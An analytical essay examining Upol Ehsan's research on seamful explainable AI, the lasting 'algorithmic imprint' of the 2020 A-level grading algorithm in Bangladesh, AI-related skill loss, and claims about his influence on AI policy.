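A record of colleagues' decisions grows only as people use a system. Ehsan hopes to use seamful design to find many of the system's weaknesses before people start using it. He borrowed the idea from ubiquitous computing, the study of computers built into everyday surroundings, where Matthew Chalmers and others had developed it.

In a Georgia Tech feature, Ehsan described seamless design as standard practice among AI designers. He argues that it can take power away from users. On Humans of AI, he pointed out that a phone without a headphone jack looks tidier but forces its owner to use wireless headphones, and that a smooth laptop touchpad removes the edge a blind person might feel for.

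His everyday example of the alternative is a map of Wi-Fi dead zones. The map doesn't improve the signal, but it lets the owner put a bookcase in a dead zone and take video calls somewhere else.

The equivalent for AI is a loan officer whose software rejects an applicant the officer has known for years. The software lists the five main features behind the decision, and none of them looks wrong. In the podcast version, the officer and the applicant are in Bangladesh, and the developers trained the system on American data, where a farmer's wealth would appear differently. An officer who knew this would have a reason to challenge the rejection.

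Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2022) give a more exact version in *Seamful XAI*. Ahmed, one of the bank's best customers, has four active loans. The bank's software, last updated in 2020, rejects him because it still applies that year's limit of three. A regulatory change raised the limit to five in 2021. If Nadia, the loan officer, knew about the mismatch, she could send his application for manual review.

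The second version is more useful to an officer. "Trained on American data" casts doubt on every decision the software makes in Bangladesh without showing which applicants it has misjudged. If Nadia knows about the outdated limit, she can check the applications from people with four or five loans. Participants in the paper's study also saw a need for this kind of detail, and one wanted to see what share of the AI's decisions each seam affected so that users could deal with the important seams first.

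Ehsan and his co-authors think teams should fix known problems, such as the bank's outdated limit, when they can. They would show users the problems that teams cannot fix yet, for example because regulation delays an update. Ehsan's medical example is a cancer system that still recommends an old standard of care because its developers are not allowed to update a regulated product whenever the guidelines change.

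### How a team chooses what to show

The paper sets out a three-step process. A team first imagines breakdowns, such as a loan officer relying too heavily on the software. It then looks for causes by asking how it could make the breakdown happen on purpose, working through six stages from data collection to maintenance. Finally, it writes each cause as a gap between expectation and reality. In Ahmed's case, the designers expected the loan limit to match current rules, but the rules had changed.

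In the last step, the team decides which seams to show the user. It shows a seam if knowing about it helps the user act on the advice, contest it or adapt it to another purpose. It can hide the others so that the user doesn't have to read dozens of warnings.

This choice gives the company much control over what users learn about its product. Ehsan said on Humans of AI that some seams would help users but expose the company to legal liability, so the legal, product and data science teams have to decide together. He finds the negotiation "beautiful". A participant in the study was less sure, and asked who would win if the product team's sales strategy conflicted with the ethics team's aims. Ehsan and colleagues report that participants advised agreeing on goals beforehand, but they also allow teams to rank seams by how well they fit business goals. A company that ranks seams this way could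 hide the weakness users most need to know about.

The researchers tried the process with 43 people, including product managers, designers, data scientists, researchers and five loan officers. In online sessions that lasted 65 minutes on average, each participant worked through Nadia's case and then applied the method to a product they knew. Only one knew anything about seamful design beforehand. Together they identified 85 seams and chose to show 47. Thirty-five of those 47 arose after deployment, in the data people enter, how they use the results, or updates and maintenance. One participant applied the method to airline pricing software trained on data from before the pandemic. The participant said travel agents who knew this would neither trust its prices blindly nor reject them all.

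The study shows that people can learn the method in about an hour and use it to think of plausible weaknesses. Nobody used a working lending system, so the study does not show that loan officers make better decisions when they can see the seams. Participants said that seams would help users, but they had already watched an introductory video explaining why. The paper also calls these findings formative and leaves the effect on users to future work. The users here are loan officers, so an applicant like Ahmed would benefit only if the officer chose to act.

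On the podcast in 2023, Ehsan said that Fortune 500 companies were using the method for responsible AI work, but that confidentiality agreements prevented him from naming them. He added that two companies were using it to rethink red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. Posner wrote in 2025 that several Fortune 500 companies, also unnamed, use it to stress-test generative AI tools. The *Seamful XAI* paper reports no corporate use. Confidentiality is normal in consulting and the claim may well be true, but neither Ehsan nor Posner describes a result from these companies that an outsider could check. Ehsan also has a commercial interest in the method, since he described his research and consulting business as intertwined.

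Other researchers have begun to extend seamful design. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that Ehsan and his co-authors look for seams in how an organization builds and deploys a system, not inside the model. It applies the idea to the model's internal workings by adapting a technique called activation patching for non-experts. In activation patching, researchers replace part of a model's internal activity and see how the output changes. The designer must still decide which parts of the mechanism to reveal and what a non-expert could do with them.

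## Responsibility for harm after an algorithm is withdrawn

Ehsan's third claim is that an algorithm can keep causing harm after its owner switches it off. In his 2023 interview with Georgia Tech, he said that people assess an algorithm's impact "from its deployment to its destruction" and assume that the harm ends there, which he called "the fundamental flaw in our thinking". His main evidence is the 2020 grading of A-levels, the British school-leaving exams.

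### How the boards graded students without exams

Students in more than 160 countries take A-levels, many of them in former British colonies, and universities around the world use the results to choose applicants. Two UK-based boards, Cambridge and Edexcel, run the exams in Bangladesh, and Ofqual regulates both. When the pandemic closed schools in March 2020, Cambridge cancelled the exams in the UK, and about three days later it cancelled them everywhere else.

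In *The Algorithmic Imprint*, Ehsan, Singh and colleagues (2022) describe the grading process that replaced the exams. Teachers estimated each student's grade in each subject from mock exams, classwork and earlier results, and ranked the students in each subject without ties. A statistical procedure then adjusted the estimates, using the ranking and the results of earlier students at the same school. This may have been intended to guard against schools that estimated too generously, but a strong student could lose a grade because earlier students had done badly. The paper lists the procedure's inputs but doesn't give its formula, and acknowledges that the procedure contained no sophisticated machine learning.

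The method was poorly suited to Bangladesh. Many students there do most of their studying in the last 30 to 60 days before an exam, so their earlier classwork was a poor guide to how they would have performed. Few of the schools in the study had kept careful records, so some teachers set mock exams made up of five to ten years of past papers, and many students copied from the official answer keys. Teachers also traditionally mark mocks harshly to make students work harder. Many assumed that the algorithm would raise their estimates to correct for this, but it did not. All the participants said that the boards had never asked for their views.

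Cambridge released the results on 11 August 2020, and students protested in many countries. Those in the UK argued that the algorithm was biased against poorer students. On 17 August Cambridge withdrew the grades worldwide and promised that nobody would receive a grade below their teacher's estimate.

Ehsan told Georgia Tech that students in Bangladesh "were protesting just as much as the U.K. kids" but that the press never covered them. He sees this as part of a wider pattern in which people in the Global South live with algorithms designed in the Global North, and few outsiders hear what happens to them. Journalists may also have overlooked the students in Bangladesh for the simpler reason that the boards, the regulator and the ministers they could question were all in the UK.

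### What survived in the revised grades

The researchers interviewed 33 students and 14 teachers, most of them in Dhaka. They began in July 2021, after months of informal conversations to win the trust of people who feared retribution. The interviews averaged about an hour, and 44 of the 47 participants gave a second one. Many also shared emails that supported their accounts.

The boards dropped the statistical adjustment, but nobody graded the students again. One teacher said, "the ghost of the algorithm is still there". The most important finding is that teachers had to rank every student in strict order when they estimated grades, and all of them said they would have graded differently without that requirement. A teacher who thought two students equally good might therefore have given them different grades, and that difference would have remained after the withdrawal.

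This is a clear mechanism for the imprint, but the study does not measure how large the effect was. The revision raised or preserved the grades of all 33 students, and nobody checked how many of those grades a fresh assessment would have changed. The teachers were also answering a hypothetical question at least a year after the event.

Other effects were emotional. One teacher with more than 20 years' experience had 83 missed calls in two hours on results day and began to doubt their worth as a teacher. The boards did not pay teachers for the extra work. Students, who had paid about $574 to register for each subject, remained angry even after their grades improved. In the second interviews, the researchers explained the idea of an imprint and asked participants to use it to reflect on the events. Several then said it helped them identify the source of their distress. These answers show that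 the idea made sense to them, but are weak evidence that the algorithm caused the distress, because the researchers had just suggested that explanation.

The pandemic is another possible cause. Teachers would probably have had to estimate grades from patchy records once the exams were cancelled, even without an algorithm. Ehsan and colleagues count both the estimates and the ranking as parts of the imprint, but the case is much stronger for the ranking, which the boards required because the algorithm needed it.

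The paper has no limitations section, though it says that its timeline follows Cambridge's dates and that the implications it draws are a starting point. But it also says that a demand for rankings can "permanently and harmfully" alter relations between teachers and students. The interviews cannot establish that, and they also describe students bringing their teachers flowers and apologies once the grades rose.

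### From one exam to algorithms in general

In the Georgia Tech interview, Ehsan went further than the paper. He said that "algorithms leave imprints that are often immutable" and that being made of software does not give them an undo button. The paper also mentions the missing undo button, but its central claim is that removing an algorithm "does not necessarily" undo its consequences, which one good case is enough to prove. To show that imprints are often immutable, he would need many cases and evidence that nobody could have repaired the damage. In this case, the boards could have asked teachers for new grades without a ranking, although that would have taken time and university places were at stake.

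He also compared the aftermath of colonial rule to the faint marks left after erasing pencil. He said that British infrastructure outlasted British rule, and that an algorithm's impact can outlast the algorithm in the same way. The comparison helps explain why a decision made in Britain caused such resentment in Dhaka. It is of little use for judging how long an algorithm's effects last, since colonial rule shaped institutions over generations and the adjusted grades stood for six days. To support the comparison, the feature cites a student's remark about paying an "ex-colonizer" for a certificate. In the paper, the student says "my colonizer" and is complaining about having to take British exams at all, a requirement that predated the algorithm.

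In the interview, Ehsan said that he had "a moral reason" for the research and wanted it to change policy. The feature reports that the harm persisted but omits the ranking, which explains how it persisted and is the best evidence in the paper.

Other cases give the general claim some support. The paper's second example is Facebook, which stopped using its facial recognition algorithm while models trained on the data remained in other parts of the company. This is partly a case of incomplete withdrawal. A clearer example comes from a 2018 study of accountants, described in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (June 2026). The accountants had relied on an automated system, which did not use AI, for more than a decade. When they lost it, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

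The same article reports that experienced endoscopists in Poland found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before they had an AI tool. In the three months after it arrived, they found them in 22.4 percent of the procedures they did without it. The tool was still in use on other days, so it had not been withdrawn. The result is also contested. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, that the study covered only 19 endoscopists, and that detection of advanced growths did not significantly decline.

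Ehsan has since studied skill loss himself. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), he, McNutt and colleagues followed an AI system for planning radiation treatment through its first year of routine use at a North American hospital group. The 42 participants were cancer doctors, medical physicists, treatment planners and administrators. Planning became 15 percent faster, but after a few months some specialists grew uneasy. One said, "My intuition is rusting," and admitted to approving plans too quickly.

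The researchers responded by adding social transparency to the system, with precautions against the surveillance that participants in the 2021 study had feared. Only clinicians could see the record of colleagues' decisions, they could hide their names, and the hospital kept the record separate from performance measures. The study relied on interviews, workshops and sessions in which specialists thought aloud as they worked. These methods can reveal a worry that performance figures miss, but comparing plans made without AI before and after that year would show more directly whether the specialists had lost skill.

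A single check at withdrawal would miss some of these effects, because a grade can preserve a ranking, a new model can reuse old data, and a worker can forget how to do a task. When Ehsan joined Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Georgia Tech reported that he planned to classify the harms that follow a model's withdrawal and design a way to anticipate them. That work would make the claim that harm continues after withdrawal easier to test than another general warning would.

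### Reparations and moral repair

Ehsan also told Georgia Tech that reparations should be considered when an algorithm harms a group of people. The paper asks regulators and activists to demand more than the algorithm's removal, but it doesn't propose reparations or specify what that would involve. Ehsan didn't say in the interview who should pay or how to calculate the amount. In the A-level case, the teachers' claim would be the easiest to settle because they did identifiable work for no pay. A student whose grade rose but who still felt wronged has no obvious financial loss.

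*After Harm* (2025), an article in Science and Engineering Ethics, offers another answer for such students. It adopts the idea of the algorithmic imprint and argues that regulation concentrates on preventing harm and neglects people whom an algorithm has already harmed. It says that neither withdrawing the system nor reversing its decisions is enough, and that a fuller response requires "moral repair", which in ethics usually means acknowledging a wrong and trying to restore trust. Moral repair fits the students' complaints better than compensation does. One student said that the boards never explicitly admitted to removing the algorithm and "lacked the courage to own up to their mistakes". The apologies the paper describes came from students, who had blamed their teachers for the boards' decision.

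### Whether accountability needs explanations

Ehsan connected this claim to his work on explanations when he told Posner, "You cannot have responsible AI without accountability, and you cannot have accountability without explainability". The first half is easy to accept, but the second is doubtful, partly because of the A-level case.

The boards first described the procedure around 31 July, six weeks after teachers had submitted their grades. Only two of the 47 participants recognized the formula when the researchers discussed it with them. Yet protesters forced the boards to abandon the procedure within a week of the results. They could see that the grades were unfair without knowing how the formula had produced them.

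Outside testing can work in the same way. Ehsan and colleagues mention the Gender Shades studies, which exposed bias in commercial facial recognition systems and helped persuade companies to discontinue them. *NULab Core Faculty Alan Mislove Co-Authors Research on Discriminatory Ad Algorithms* (Mello-Klein) describes a finding by Northeastern researchers that Facebook is more likely to show Black users an advertisement if it pictures a Black person. They established this by comparing who saw which advertisements, without an explanation of each delivery. Liability law could add a financial penalty. If the owner must pay for any harm its system causes, a court can order payment without knowing why the system made the decision. Such a rule would also make it harder for a company to let an employee take the blame, as in Ehsan's firewall story.

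But audits and liability leave gaps. An audit can show that a system treats one group worse without showing whether it misjudged a particular applicant. Someone who sues must usually show that the system caused the loss, and the reasons for its decision may be the best evidence. Without enough information, people can also blame the wrong party. In Bangladesh, students turned on their teachers because they could not reach the boards. One student said the idea of the imprint later made it clear that they should hold "the UK boards" accountable.

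That student needed an account of who had demanded the ranking and why, which Ehsan's broad definition of explainability would include. That definition makes his argument much more plausible, but the argument no longer gives a reason to prefer explanations of individual decisions over audits or good records. Records matter most after a withdrawal, when an auditor may have no working system to test.

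Ehsan's line that people who are not at the table end up on the menu suggests a different remedy, which is to include them in decisions. A perfect explanation of each grade in August would not have given Bangladeshi teachers a say. If the boards had consulted them in April, the teachers could have warned that schools lacked records and marked mocks harshly. The paper recommends this kind of participation, and its evidence supports that recommendation more directly than it supports the link between accountability and explainability.

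### Bangladesh's AI policy and the claims about NIST and the UN

In his Channel 24 interview, "The AI Storm is Coming - Is Bangladesh Ready?", Ehsan advised mitigating misuse first. Bangladesh's previous government used its Digital Security Act to arrest journalists and silence opponents, according to *Bangladesh’s AI Moment* in Policy Magazine. The article describes a proposed AI framework that borrows from the EU's AI Act and divides oversight among existing ministries, and it warns that the safeguards will depend on the institutions that enforce them.

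But guarding against misuse would not have prevented the A-level case. The boards used the formula for its intended purpose, and the harm came from assumptions about schools that did not hold in Bangladesh. A policy that followed Ehsan's own research would also have to cover well-meant systems designed abroad, including after their owners withdraw them. Bangladesh still has time to consider this. The Financial Express' *Bangladesh drafting human-centric AI policy* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the responsible minister said the government was still preparing its policy. Posner mentions Ehsan's work toward a national strategy but does not identify any provision that came from him.

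The claims about his influence elsewhere are larger. Georgia Tech wrote in 2024 that his research had "informed the United Nations' algorithmic reparations policies". Posner says his research has shaped AI policies at the UN, and the Berkman Klein Center says in its profile, *Prof. Upol Ehsan*, that the UN and NIST have used his work "to govern AI systems". None of them names a UN agency or a policy document. The universities' statement that NIST "incorporated" his work is unverified, and it could mean that NIST adopted his method or only that a supporting document cites one of his papers. The reparations claim is also unverified, and it is harder to assess because the 2022 paper contains no proposal for reparations that the UN could have taken up.
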